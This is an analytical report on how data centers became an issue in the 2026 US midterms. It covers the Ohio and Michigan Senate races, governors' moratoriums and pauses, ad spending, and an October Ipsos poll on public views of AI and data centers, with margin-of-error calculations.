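Brown had once welcomed data centers too. In 2010, during his first Senate term, he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015 he issued a press release celebrating Amazon's arrival in New Albany. Sivaraman found no other public statement by Brown on data centers from his three decades in Congress.

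Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, publicized the 2015 press release. It showed that Brown had changed his mind, but one press release is minor compared with Husted's six years of promoting the industry, and Brown played no part in Ohio's tax law.

Brown's change of position risked alienating some unions. A Columbus union leader estimated in May that data centers provided at least 40% of his members' working hours. The Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council had endorsed Brown in March, but ACT Ohio, the building trades' statewide political organization, was still neutral in July, and the Cleveland trades council had endorsed Husted. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati and former speechwriter for a Democratic governor, told Signal Ohio that Brown had decided to try to win and that unions had lost much of their power to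 deliver votes.

Husted also shifted his position. On 22 July he was still defending the industry, telling a conservative podcast that everyone uses data centers and so "we are the problem". In an interview later that month, he said Ohio should stop awarding the tax exemption, which WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026) says he "once fiercely backed". He added that data-center companies had "earned that backlash" because they had explained the benefits badly and had not offered to do things like pay local energy bills.

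Husted told Spectrum News that his position had not really shifted, since he had always tried to make the companies pay local property taxes and hire locally. He may have, but that doesn't explain why he changed his mind on the sales tax.

By August, both candidates opposed the tax break, said data centers should pay for their own power, and wanted local communities to decide on projects. Neither supported a moratorium, though 71% of Ohioans did in a Bowling Green State University poll. The candidates still disagreed mostly about who had caused the problem, and Husted had the longer record to defend on that question.

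Neither candidate impressed opponents of data centers. Austin Baurichter, a volunteer for Conserve Ohio, which is collecting signatures for a 2027 ballot measure, compared the candidates' promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. He also estimated that about 65% of the group's members were conservatives or had voted for Trump in 2024. If he was right, many of the state's strongest opponents of data centers were voters Husted needed.

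### Ramaswamy's promise to halt approvals

Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025. But in early August 2026 he went further than either Senate candidate, promising that, if elected, he would issue an executive order halting approval of all new data centers in Ohio until the legislature passed a law setting conditions for them.

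Under his plan, people living near a data center would get free electricity and lower property taxes, and the companies would have to meet all air and water standards. He wrote that he was not "pro-data center" but "pro-Ohio", and that he had played no part in the existing projects. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) described his promise as a call for a moratorium.

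Ramaswamy's Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, a former director of the state health department, had announced a "conditional moratorium" in July. Her plan would allow a data center to go ahead if it covered its full utility costs, used union labor and met transparency and environmental standards. Ramaswamy's halt would have covered every new project until legislators acted, so it was stricter in the short run. It might also have lasted a long time, since the same legislature had just failed to agree on a smaller tax break.

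A halt on new approvals would do little about projects already approved. Local governments control zoning, so a governor would presumably have to act through state permits.

Ramaswamy's promise still mattered for Husted. ACT Ohio had endorsed Ramaswamy before he made it, and he was willing to annoy those unions to distance himself from the issue. He had no record of approving data centers, so he could disown the data center boom in a way Husted could not.

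### The memo to AI companies

On 18 August the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which runs the party's Senate campaigns, sent leading AI companies a one-page memo titled "Ohio Data Center Risk". *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) made the memo public the next day.

The committee wrote that its private polling showed a "dead heat" in Ohio and that data centers were the new problem in the race. It said Brown had made them his "de facto opponent" and was using the issue "because it works." In the most widely quoted line, the committee said data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck."

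Most of the memo was about what would happen to the companies if Husted lost. The NRSC argued that if data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would notice, "and they will not go near the next one". It predicted that they would treat Ohio as their reason to oppose data centers, and that the campaign against data centers would spread far beyond the state. The committee said a party could not repair the "toxic brand" of an entire industry, and that the companies had to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one".

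The committee also offered a message for Republican candidates. It said Americans preferred, "by overwhelming margins", a Republican who would allow data centers only where local people had voted for them and the developers paid for their own power, water and other utilities, over a Democrat who wanted to stop all construction and so let China win the AI race.

That comparison did not fit the Ohio race, because Brown had not proposed to stop construction and he too wanted local communities to decide and companies to pay. The message could not be expected to produce the same margin against an opponent with nearly the same policy. It also went further than Husted, who called data centers a local decision. A binding vote of residents on each project is a much stronger rule than leaving the matter to a county commission, and it would make it harder to build as quickly as the White House wanted.

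The NRSC memo is good evidence that Republican strategists were worried, but weaker evidence of how many votes data centers were changing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times article, called the memo a "desperate plea" for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign. A party asking for such help has reason to present the race as winnable and the companies' image as the main obstacle.

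Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* reports that Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the AI industry, had raised $75 million for the year's federal elections. Brown's campaign manager responded to the leaked memo by telling Downs that Husted was "begging" his corporate friends for a bailout, and Democrats used the leak to raise money.

### The ratepayer bill

Husted responded to Brown mainly with a bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he introduced in July, a day after Brown released an ad attacking him. A similar bill by Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, passed the House 417 to 3 in mid-September. Husted then tried to get the House bill through the Senate.

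The bill would have required state utility regulators to consider a federal standard for very large electricity customers. Under that standard, a data center would pay for the grid upgrades it made necessary. Regulators would have had one year to begin considering the standard and two years to finish. The bill would have put part of Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law, but regulators could still have rejected the standard.

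Husted first asked the Senate to pass the ratepayer bill by unanimous consent, but one senator objected, which was enough to block it. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) described the bill as Congress's first real attempt to address voters' anger over data centers.

On 30 September, in one of the last votes before senators went home to campaign, Republican leaders tried again to take up the voluntary ratepayer protection bill. The motion got 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) lists the four Democrats who voted for it as Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. The other 53 votes must have come from the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Husted.

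Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called Husted's bill "toothless" and "a fraud". Democrats preferred a proposal by Martin Heinrich of New Mexico that would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, to write binding rules. Husted told reporters that his bill was "the only game in town", and John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of blocking it to deny Republicans a win.

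Both sides had a point. "Toothless" was a fair description, since the bill only asked regulators to consider an issue. "Fraud" was harder to justify, because nearly every House Democrat supported the bill. The Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) points out that Democrats also knew passing it could help Husted's campaign.

Husted oversold the bill. He told the Senate it was the only available path to lower electricity prices, and his spokeswoman described his legislation as "requiring data center companies to pay for the power they use". The House bill required nothing of the companies. It also dealt with grid upgrades, while much of the pressure on Ohio electricity bills came from the wholesale market, where PJM's most recent auction fell 6.8 gigawatts short of the supply the grid needed. Husted's own version did cover power generation,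 according to ABC News, but it too relied on state standards.

Experts told Sivaraman that federal legislation would do little to lower bills, as critics had also said of the pledge. Ohio's commission had already approved AEP Ohio's special rate for data centers in 2025. A bill to extend that treatment statewide stalled in the legislature in June, and passing it would probably have done more for Ohio households than anything the Senate voted on. Joshua Basseches, an energy policy professor at Case Western Reserve University, expected legal challenges even to Husted's narrow bill, as states and the federal government fought over who had authority. Mandatory federal rules like those Democrats wanted would presumably have faced more challenges.

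### What the Ohio polls showed

The public polls of summer 2026 put Brown well ahead:

| When reported | Poll | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week before 19 August | Fox News | Brown 53%, Husted 45% |
| 18 August | NRSC private polling | "Dead heat" |

Signal Ohio reported that two recent Fox News polls both showed Brown 8 points ahead. The 53–45 result appears in The Daily Beast's *GOP Panics Over New Threat That Could Sink MAGA Senator*. The NRSC's figure deserves less weight because the committee chose what to reveal from its own polling. Still, the Cook Political Report rated the race a toss-up in late September, so not everyone thought Brown was safely ahead, despite Fox's numbers.

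These polls cannot show that data centers moved the race. That would take a series of polls by one pollster, starting before Brown's first ad in July and ending well after it, and ideally a question about why people had changed their minds. An identical lead in two polls does not indicate a shift between them. Fox News headlined its August results with economic anxiety and concerns about the candidates. Rising electricity bills may well have contributed to that anxiety, but so did many other costs unrelated to Husted's time as lieutenant governor.

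Brown's lead does not appear to have grown in the autumn either. He won by about five points on 3 November, three points less than his lead in Fox's August poll.

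## How Republicans in Michigan and other states broke with the White House

Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, went further than Husted. On 20 August, the day after Axios published the NRSC's memo about Ohio, he called for a one-year moratorium on new data centers in his state. Several other Republicans changed their positions that summer, though some changed little more than their wording.

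Rogers, a former congressman and FBI agent, was running for the Senate seat of Gary Peters, a retiring Democrat. Republicans saw the race as one of their best chances to gain a seat because Rogers had lost the 2024 race for Michigan's other Senate seat by just over 19,000 votes, according to Bridge Michigan (2026). His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, was a former public health official from the left of the Democratic Party. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the Cook Political Report rated the race a toss-up. Rogers sided with Trump on most subjects and promised to "stand with" him, which made his call for a moratorium more surprising.

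### Michigan's local disputes

The state's biggest dispute was over the Stargate site in Saline Township, a complex that Bridge Michigan values at $56 billion. Most residents opposed it. According to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* (2026), the companies threatened to sue, and the township's leaders gave in because they feared they could not afford to fight them in court. Both Trump and Gretchen Whitmer, Michigan's Democratic governor, supported the project. Whitmer laughed as she apparently told Oracle's chief executive, "We're used to people saying no and doing it anyway." Her support meant that a Republican could criticize data centers without criticizing only his own side.

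Residents had more success against other projects. In Allen Park, a working-class suburb of Detroit, hundreds of people protested a 26-megawatt data center, and city leaders voted it down. Voters in rural Augusta Township, where neither party dominates, rejected a rezoning that would have allowed one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gibraltar, where a developer wanted to put a 100-megawatt data center in a former steel plant, began a one-year moratorium in March. Mason, south of Lansing, repealed an ordinance it had passed in February to allow data centers.

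The University of Michigan planned a $1.2 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township for nuclear weapons research, according to Gardner's *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center* (2026). The township tried another approach, targeting the center's power supply instead of the building. It approved a six-month halt on large utility structures in the same week that Rogers changed his position, as Braddock reported in *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures* (2026).

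State politicians disagreed on how to respond. In February, Republicans and Democrats in the Michigan House sponsored three bills to temporarily halt new data centers, according to WKAR's *Michigan House reps call for moratorium on data centers* (2026). In June, Democrats in the state Senate instead proposed permanent rules that would cap water use, make data centers pay up front for at least 20 years of power costs, and restrict officials' use of non-disclosure agreements, according to Jackson's *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (2026). In July, Whitmer promoted a voluntary pledge, much like Trump's, under which developers would pay for grid upgrades and protect water supplies.

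Opposition to data centers in Michigan came from voters in both parties but was much stronger among Democrats. In April, Emerson College Polling's *Perry Johnson & John James Tied for GOP Nomination for Governor* (2026) found that likely Democratic primary voters opposed data centers by 63% to 22%, and likely Republican primary voters by 45% to 33%. By August, 62% of all likely voters opposed data center development in the state, according to Allnutt's *El-Sayed, Rogers face voter opposition to data centers in crucial Senate race* (2026).

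### El-Sayed's position and the Democratic primary

El-Sayed's position was fairly mild at first. In December 2025, he wrote that data centers could bring good union jobs "if they're done right", in an answer that The ‘Gander's *Michigan’s US Senate candidates weigh in on data centers and AI* (2025) printed in full. He wanted federal standards to keep household rates down and hold companies to their promises on jobs. Rogers did not answer The ‘Gander's question.

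In January, when he was far behind in the polls, El-Sayed turned these ideas into a plan called "Terms of Engagement". *Michigan Senate primary puts data center politics to the test* (Cama, 2026) reports the version he described in a July debate. Developers would have to use union labor, make the grid more reliable, and not affect utility rates or local water. They would also have to negotiate a community benefits agreement and put the promised money in an escrow account held by a third party. Officials could shut down a data center that broke the terms. The plan was much stricter than the voluntary pledges of Trump and Whitmer.

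Bridge Michigan's *Senate primary heats up* (2026) describes a late July rally outside the Saline construction site, where he went further. According to Keith, he said he stood with state and local officials who wanted no more approvals "until we have federal-level guardrails".

Journalists disagreed about which moratoriums, if any, he supported. *Data center foes win big in Tuesday's primaries* (Cama and Crampton, 2026) reports that he endorsed local and state moratoriums, but not a federal one, until Congress passed national protections. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* reports that he called for both state and federal moratoriums. The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reports that he stopped short of calling for any moratorium. Cama and Crampton's account fits his own words best, since he asked for federal rules but supported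 state and local officials who wanted to stop approvals until those rules existed.

El-Sayed won the primary on 4 August by about 1% of the vote, according to T&D World, a trade magazine for the power industry. He beat Haley Stevens, a more moderate congresswoman who wanted data centers in Michigan as long as they paid their own utility bills and fair taxes. El-Sayed accused her of taking money from political committees linked to the state's two largest utilities. Her campaign denied it, but PBS rated the denial "mostly false".

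Inside Climate News counted at least 14 opponents of data centers who beat supporters in Michigan's Republican and Democratic primaries. One was Steve Carra, a Republican state representative who won despite nearly $300,000 of spending against him by groups tied to the utility Consumers Energy. Another was William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, who won the Democratic nomination for a competitive House seat around Lansing. He wanted a national moratorium on data centers and made them the subject of his first television ad.

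The article omits how many opponents of data centers lost, so its count cannot show how often the position helped. Keith reported that the issue was not the centerpiece of El-Sayed's campaign, and Bridge Michigan wrote that campaign finance dominated the race because outside groups supporting Stevens had outspent him 11 to 1. Elsewhere, Democrats who campaigned on crackdowns lost House primaries in New York and Utah in June. Nancy Mace, a Republican who wanted a moratorium in South Carolina, lost her primary for governor.

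### Rogers's call for a moratorium

In July, Rogers held the usual Republican position. He told the Detroit television station WXYZ that data centers should follow grid and environmental rules, but that a community that wanted one should be able to have it and get a "direct benefit". He wanted any additional tax revenue to go toward property tax refunds. The NRSC recommended a similar message a few weeks later.

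Critics of leaving the decision to communities pointed to Saline. Lawrence argued that this position amounted to supporting data centers, because a small township could not withstand a lawsuit from some of the world's richest companies.

Answering a question at a news conference on 20 August, Rogers said, "I think we need to take a pause, probably". He then told The Detroit News that he wanted a one-year data center moratorium in Michigan so the state could set up a fair and open approval process, as Cama reported in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (2026). He also wanted rules to protect water, prevent higher utility prices and stop "pay-to-play schemes". He opposed a federal ban.

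The moratorium was a real change from Rogers's July position, because a township that wanted a data center would now have to wait instead of being free to build one. But Michigan politicians would have to impose the moratorium, and a US senator has no vote in the state legislature. Rogers still agreed with the White House about a national halt to construction, which he could have voted on in Washington. He also left unclear whether the moratorium would end after a year or last until the new approval process was ready.

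Rogers did not explain why he had changed his mind since July, and his campaign did not immediately answer Politico's questions. The same day, he launched a group called "Democrats for Mike Rogers", so he was courting the voters who disliked data centers most. Supporting a moratorium was also less unusual among Michigan Republicans than among Republicans nationally, since some state legislators had sponsored one in February.

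El-Sayed replied on X with a raised-eyebrow emoji. He had already joked that companies were building data centers so that Rogers could make AI videos of himself "looking swole", a reference to an edited photo, promoted by Rogers's campaign, that gave him enormous muscles. Allnutt reported that Rogers held up to $250,000 in a Blackstone real estate trust that backs data centers, while El-Sayed held only mutual funds.

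Patteson and Merino wrote that Rogers had gone further than El-Sayed and further than any other Republican nominee. Both claims are doubtful. If Cama and Crampton are right, El-Sayed had endorsed state moratoriums about three weeks earlier that would have lasted until Congress acted, which could have taken much longer than a year. Among Republicans, Ramaswamy had already promised to halt approvals in Ohio, and Chuck Gray, who won the primary for Wyoming's House seat on 18 August, had called for a federal ban. Gray's position was the sharper break with Trump, because Congress could pass a federal ban.

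### The Michigan polls

Before the primary, Republicans seemed to want El-Sayed as their opponent. The NRSC ran at least one ad campaign promoting him, and Stevens argued that it did so because he would be easier to beat. A poll for the state's largest teachers' union supported her argument. Jewish Insider's *New Michigan Senate poll shows El-Sayed at disadvantage against Republican challenger* (2026) reports that Stevens led Rogers by 2 points, while El-Sayed trailed him by 7.

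After the primary, most polls put El-Sayed slightly ahead. The August figures in the table below come from FOX 2 Detroit's *Abdul El-Sayed and Mike Rogers latest polls* (2026) and Jewish Insider's *Poll* (2026). The October results from Fox News and Marist come from Goddard's *El-Sayed Barely Ahead in Michigan's Senate Race* (2026) and Political Wire's *Abdul El-Sayed Just Ahead in Michigan Senate Race* (2026). Both Mitchell polls appear in CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed widens lead over Mike Rogers to 7 points* (2026).

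| Poll, 2026 | El-Sayed | Rogers | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Susquehanna, 11–17 August | 46% | 39% | El-Sayed +7 |
| AARP, August | 48% | 47% | El-Sayed +1 |
| Fox News, August | 47% | 51% | Rogers +4 |
| Fox News, reported 1 October | 50% | 49% | El-Sayed +1 |
| Mitchell, early October | 45.6% | 41.4% | El-Sayed +4 |
| Marist, reported 21 October | 50% | 48% | El-Sayed +2 |
| Mitchell, late October | 51% | 44% | El-Sayed +7 |

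The August polls differed by 11 points, and they also differed on which voters supported each candidate. In the Fox News poll, Rogers led among independents and won over a small but significant number of Democrats. In the Susquehanna poll, El-Sayed led by 22 points among independents, and no Democrats supported Rogers.

Two pollsters surveyed the race twice, and both found El-Sayed gaining ground. In Mitchell's polls, his lead grew by about 3 points in October. Fox News had Rogers ahead by 4 points in August and behind by 1 at the start of October, but part of that change may come from a difference in samples, since the first poll covered registered voters and the second only likely voters. Marist's margin of error was 4.3 points, more than twice El-Sayed's lead.

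The polls therefore show no sign that the moratorium helped Rogers. They don't rule it out either, because he might have fallen further behind without it, and Democrats had other reasons to unite behind El-Sayed after the primary. Michigan polls also deserved some caution, because an Emerson College poll in the final week before the primary had El-Sayed 16 points ahead of Stevens, and he won by about one point.

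### Pauses and conditions in other states

Republicans had good reason to worry about data centers, since companies were building most of them in predominantly Republican states. On 12 October, CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that these states had 75% of the data centers under construction and 80% of those planned. These percentages are based on the number of sites, not on their power or land use. They help explain why the dispute divided Republican candidates from the administration. Trump wanted faster construction, while Republican governors and legislators had to answer to the people living next to it.

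What Republicans proposed varied a great deal. Some asked for a halt, while others wanted conditions or just promised to protect people.

| Republican | Running for | Earlier position | Position by late August 2026 | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mike Rogers | Senate, Michigan | Communities that want data centers should have them | One-year state moratorium | Policy, but outside a senator's power |
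| Greg Abbott | Governor, Texas (incumbent) | Texas as "the epicenter of AI development" | No new grid approvals until an audit is complete | Policy, already in force |
| Stacy Garrity | Governor, Pennsylvania | The state should welcome more data centers | Temporary state moratorium | Policy, if elected |
| Tom Tiffany | Governor, Wisconsin | "Exciting new technology" | Repeal of tax incentives | Policy on taxes, not on construction |
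| Byron Donalds | Governor, Florida | "There ain't no bans coming" | Protection from higher utility rates | Mostly wording |

Abbott's change mattered most because, as a sitting governor, he could act at once. In November 2025 he had boasted about a $40 billion investment by Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By August 2026 he had announced standards for water and electricity use and called for an end to some tax incentives. He then told the state's utility commission to audit every data center seeking a permit before it could go ahead.

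The Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026) describes Abbott's action as a pause on approvals for projects that want to connect to the Texas grid. Abbott also issued orders to keep data centers from taking water that communities need or power the grid needs to operate. The pause had no fixed length, so the delay to construction would depend on how quickly the commission finished. A company that built its own power plant and never connected to the grid could presumably avoid the pause.

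Abbott was also under pressure from his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa. In one of her ads, someone asks a chatbot why their electric bill is going up, and the chatbot blames Abbott and data centers. Abbott had begun to shift his position before that ad appeared.

Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, supported Abbott's pause and added his own conditions on 24 August. According to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026), Paxton wanted to block data centers that could use Chinese technology and hold operators responsible if their AI "undermine[d] children's safety". Neither condition dealt with the more common complaints about water or electricity bills. The first let Paxton present restrictions as a way of standing up to China, which was also the White House's reason for building quickly.

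In Pennsylvania, Garrity said early in 2026 that rural parts of the state should welcome more data centers. By August she wanted a temporary statewide moratorium, which went further than the position of the Democratic governor she was challenging. Like Ramaswamy, she had never been governor, so she had no record in the office to judge the promise against.

Tiffany attacked his opponent as "Data Center David Crowley", although Crowley wanted to restrict data centers and require local approval for them. Neither candidate supported a moratorium. Repealing Wisconsin's tax incentives would have made the state less attractive to developers, but a company willing to pay full taxes could still have built there.

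Donalds changed his tone more than his policy. In Florida's Republican primary, he first mocked opponents of data centers as people who wanted to turn back the clock. A few weeks later, his side spent more than $2 million on an ad promising to "protect" Floridians from data centers that "jack up utility rates." The ad also presented him as standing with Trump, who already had a ratepayer pledge, and did not propose stopping construction. Donalds told an audience in Naples, Florida, that he did not want a data center near their homes or his own, but still argued that the country needed AI. His Democratic opponent, David Jolly, wanted a moratorium until the state had studied the effects.

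Tom Barrett, the Michigan congressman running against Lawrence, is harder to classify. He supported local control, and in an ad that began in August he said he had "stood up to my own party" and voted against giving tax dollars to data centers. Inside Climate News reports that he also supported Trump's tax bill, which included tax incentives for data centers. The ad did not mention that bill, though he may have been talking about a different vote.

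Some Republicans, like Husted in his advertising, preferred to say nothing. A party operative told NPR anonymously that the party was not commenting publicly because its members disagreed, MPR News reports.

### Trump and the party's leaders

Trump made it easier for Republicans to disagree with him. He told reporters in the week of Rogers's announcement that "if a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me". He added that if he were a mayor or governor, he would want data centers for the income they bring. Republican officials gave candidates similar freedom. One told the Washington Examiner that candidates should listen to the White House's message and then "do what's best for the community".

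Rogers and Abbott broke with the White House's policy without defying an instruction. That makes their decisions less rebellious than headlines implied, but it also suggests that Trump knew his position could lose candidates votes. He acknowledged that week that data centers "could use a little public relations help".

Trump was less accommodating by 31 August, when he wrote on Truth Social, his social media site, that people would reject a data center only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". *Republicans struggle for footing on data center response ahead of midterms* (Davidson and Brugger, 2026) reports that the post came just as House Republicans in competitive districts were returning to Washington to ask for legislation. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania responded that people in his district knew what they wanted to live next to. His Democratic opponent, Paige Cognetti, was running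 an ad that compared data centers with the companies that had once exploited the region and left it to clean up after them.

House leaders largely continued to defend data centers. In August, Speaker Mike Johnson campaigned with Barrett and called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect right now". Steve Scalise, the majority leader, told reporters that communities should choose for themselves. He said that tax revenue from a Meta project had paid for $50,000 bonuses for every teacher in one rural Louisiana parish, according to *Pressure grows on House GOP leaders to act on data centers* (Portuondo and Brugger, 2026).

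Scalise also claimed that studies "prove" data centers do not add to the cost of the grid. The claim was too broad, given what PJM customers were already paying for new transmission lines. The House passed the ratepayer bill two weeks after Trump's post, so Republicans in competitive districts could at least tell voters they had acted.

### Democrats who changed position

Many Democrats had also courted data centers. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, issued the first statewide moratorium on 14 July, before any of the Republican changes in August. Her order stops permits for up to a year for facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Hochul wanted the time to write rules protecting electricity customers, the environment and the grid.

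Hochul and Abbott took similar steps within about three weeks of each other. Her order had a size limit and a maximum length, while his depended on an audit. Abbott never called his policy a moratorium, but Texas has so many data centers that a long audit could affect more construction than New York's moratorium.

Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania made perhaps the largest change among Democratic governors. In June 2025 he said he was "proud" of a $20 billion investment by Amazon. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his order of 18 August made developers meet binding standards on electricity costs, water use and transparency. He also withdrew his earlier promises of faster permits and tax benefits. Companies could still build if they met the standards, which Garrity's moratorium would not have allowed. Shapiro nevertheless ran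 an ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers".

The issue divided Democrats in other states. Cindy Holscher, a Kansas state senator who had once welcomed data centers, won the Democratic nomination for governor after calling for a moratorium. In Wisconsin, polls had favored Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who wanted a moratorium, but Crowley, who took a more moderate position, narrowly beat her. In the Kansas Republican primary for governor, Ty Masterson won easily even though his opponents attacked him for supporting tax incentives.

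### Spending on advertisements

By the end of August, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate, according to NPR's analysis of AdImpact data, published by MPR News. Over $22 million supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats, but Democrats and their allies ran 127 different ads, compared with 67 for Republicans, and spread them over more states and races.

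Georgia makes the even split somewhat misleading. More than half of the Republican money, at least $11 million, went to ads there, where two Republicans were fighting for the nomination for governor. Six of the nine ads in that race attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones and used data centers to suggest that he was corrupt. Jones lost the June runoff to Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire.

Georgia accounted for about 30% of all spending, so Democrats could have spent only a few million dollars there. Outside Georgia, they must have outspent Republicans by very roughly $19 million to $11 million. Republicans spent heavily on the subject, but much of that money paid for attacks on another Republican.

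Races for governor attracted about $32 million of the total, House races about $8 million, and Senate races only $5.3 million. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution noted that the federal government has little role in permitting data centers, so governors face more pressure to stop them. Ohio's Senate race was an exception, since Senate candidates elsewhere talked about data centers but their campaigns and allies spent little on ads about them.

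The $45 million also includes ads that mentioned data centers only in passing. One group spent $634,795 on an ad for Crowley that promised to lower costs and make housing affordable before mentioning data centers. Counting the full cost of such ads overstates how much campaigns spent on the issue. But NPR's count ended in August, with two months of campaigning left. Mentions had risen from 62 in June to about 164 in August.

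## What the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found

ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about AI and data centers in October 2026, after months of campaign ads on the subject. Most respondents thought AI was bad for society, but respondents split evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Two-thirds opposed building new data centers in the United States. ABC News published the results on 21 October, 13 days before the election.

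### How Ipsos ran the poll

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults online from 9 to 13 October. They came from its KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel, which means Ipsos recruits members at random instead of letting people sign themselves up.

The margin of error was 2 points for the full sample, meaning that about 95% of random samples drawn the same way would give a figure within 2 points of the true one. The margin accounts for weighting, which adjusts the sample to match the population but makes the results slightly less precise.

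Ipsos asked some questions of only half the sample (1,271 to 1,274 people), which raised the margin of error to 2.8 points. Halving a sample multiplies the margin by about 1.4, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interviews. The margin is even larger for smaller groups, such as Republicans or people under 30.

These margins cover only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of respondents. Ipsos notes that polls also differ for other reasons, and in earlier polls question wording had shifted answers on data centers by far more than 2 points.

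### Good or bad for society

The poll found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Overall, 17% called it "extremely" bad and 2% called it "extremely" good, so most of those who thought AI was bad chose a milder answer.

The two figures add up to 99%, so almost everyone picked a side. Some of the 57% may therefore have leaned only slightly that way.

Younger adults were more negative about AI than older adults. ABC News reports that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those 40 and over. Among Democrats, 63% called it bad, as did 58% of independents. Republicans were more evenly divided, with 51% calling it good and 47% calling it bad.

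Half of respondents said AI was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad. Strong feelings were again mostly negative, with 15% saying extremely bad and 3% extremely good. Most Republicans (57%) thought AI was good for them, and most Democrats (55%) thought it was bad. Independents split 50% to 49%.

Half of Americans called AI good for themselves and 42% called it good for society, so at least 8% must have thought it was good for them but not for society. Many people evidently used AI despite their doubts. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that in a September survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, a majority said they used AI at least once a day, even though opinions of it had fallen sharply since December.

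### The margin of error on a gap

The 15-point gap between "bad" and "good" has a larger margin of error than either figure alone. When nearly everyone chooses one of two answers, a sample with too many people who say "bad" will also have too few who say "good", so an error of 1 point in one figure becomes an error of about 2 points in the gap.

The usual formula for the margin on a gap between two answers to the same question is:

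1.96 × √[(p + q − (p − q)²) ÷ n]

Here p is the share who said "bad", q is the share who said "good", and n is the number of interviews. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that would contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. A margin of 2 points on a single figure corresponds to a simple random sample of about 2,400 interviews, slightly fewer than the 2,545 Ipsos conducted, because weighting reduces precision.

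With p at 0.57 and q at 0.42, the part of the formula in square brackets is 0.9675 divided by 2,400. Its square root is about 0.020, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.039, or 3.9 points. The true gap was therefore probably between 11 and 19 points. If Ipsos asked only half the sample, the margin would be about 5.5 points and the gap would still be at least 9 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain why more people said "bad" than "good".

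The Republican figures are much less certain because they come from fewer people. Two other Ipsos polls that used the same panel in 2026 can help estimate their margin of error. Ipsos (2026) reported a margin of 2.6 points for Republicans in a June poll for Reuters with 4,531 interviews. Ipsos (2026) reported 5 points for Republicans in a May poll with 1,271 interviews. Adjusting either figure to October's 2,545 interviews gives about 3.5 points. If only half the October sample answered the question, the margin would be about 5 points, as in May.

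The margin of error on the gap between two answers is about twice the margin on either one, or roughly 7 points for the full sample of Republicans and 10 points for half of it. Republicans called AI good for society by 51% to 47%, a 4-point lead. With the full sample, the true result could be anywhere from an 11-point lead for "good" to a 3-point lead for "bad," so the poll cannot show which view most Republicans held. Detecting a lead that small would take about 2,350 interviews with Republicans alone, almost as many as Ipsos conducted nationwide.

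The difference between the parties is much clearer. Democrats were 16 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call AI bad for society, and the margin of error for that gap is about 5 points with the full sample or 7 with half of it.

### The risks and benefits people saw

Ipsos also asked about possible effects of the growth of AI. People could call each risk a "high risk" and say there was a "big chance" of each benefit. The table combines the results from ABC News with those in the full text of its article, which WOND Radio (2026), a New Jersey station, also carried. A dash marks a figure that ABC did not give.

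| Possible effect of AI's growth | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk: AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Over half | Over half | Over half |
| High risk: many jobs disappear | 65% | Over half | Over half | Over half |
| High risk: people lose the ability to decide things without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk: economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
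| High risk: human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Big chance: everyday tasks get easier | 34% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Big chance: the US dominates AI technology | 30% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Big chance: people become more productive | 20% | – | – | – |
| Big chance: many new jobs appear | 13% | 9% | – | 17% |

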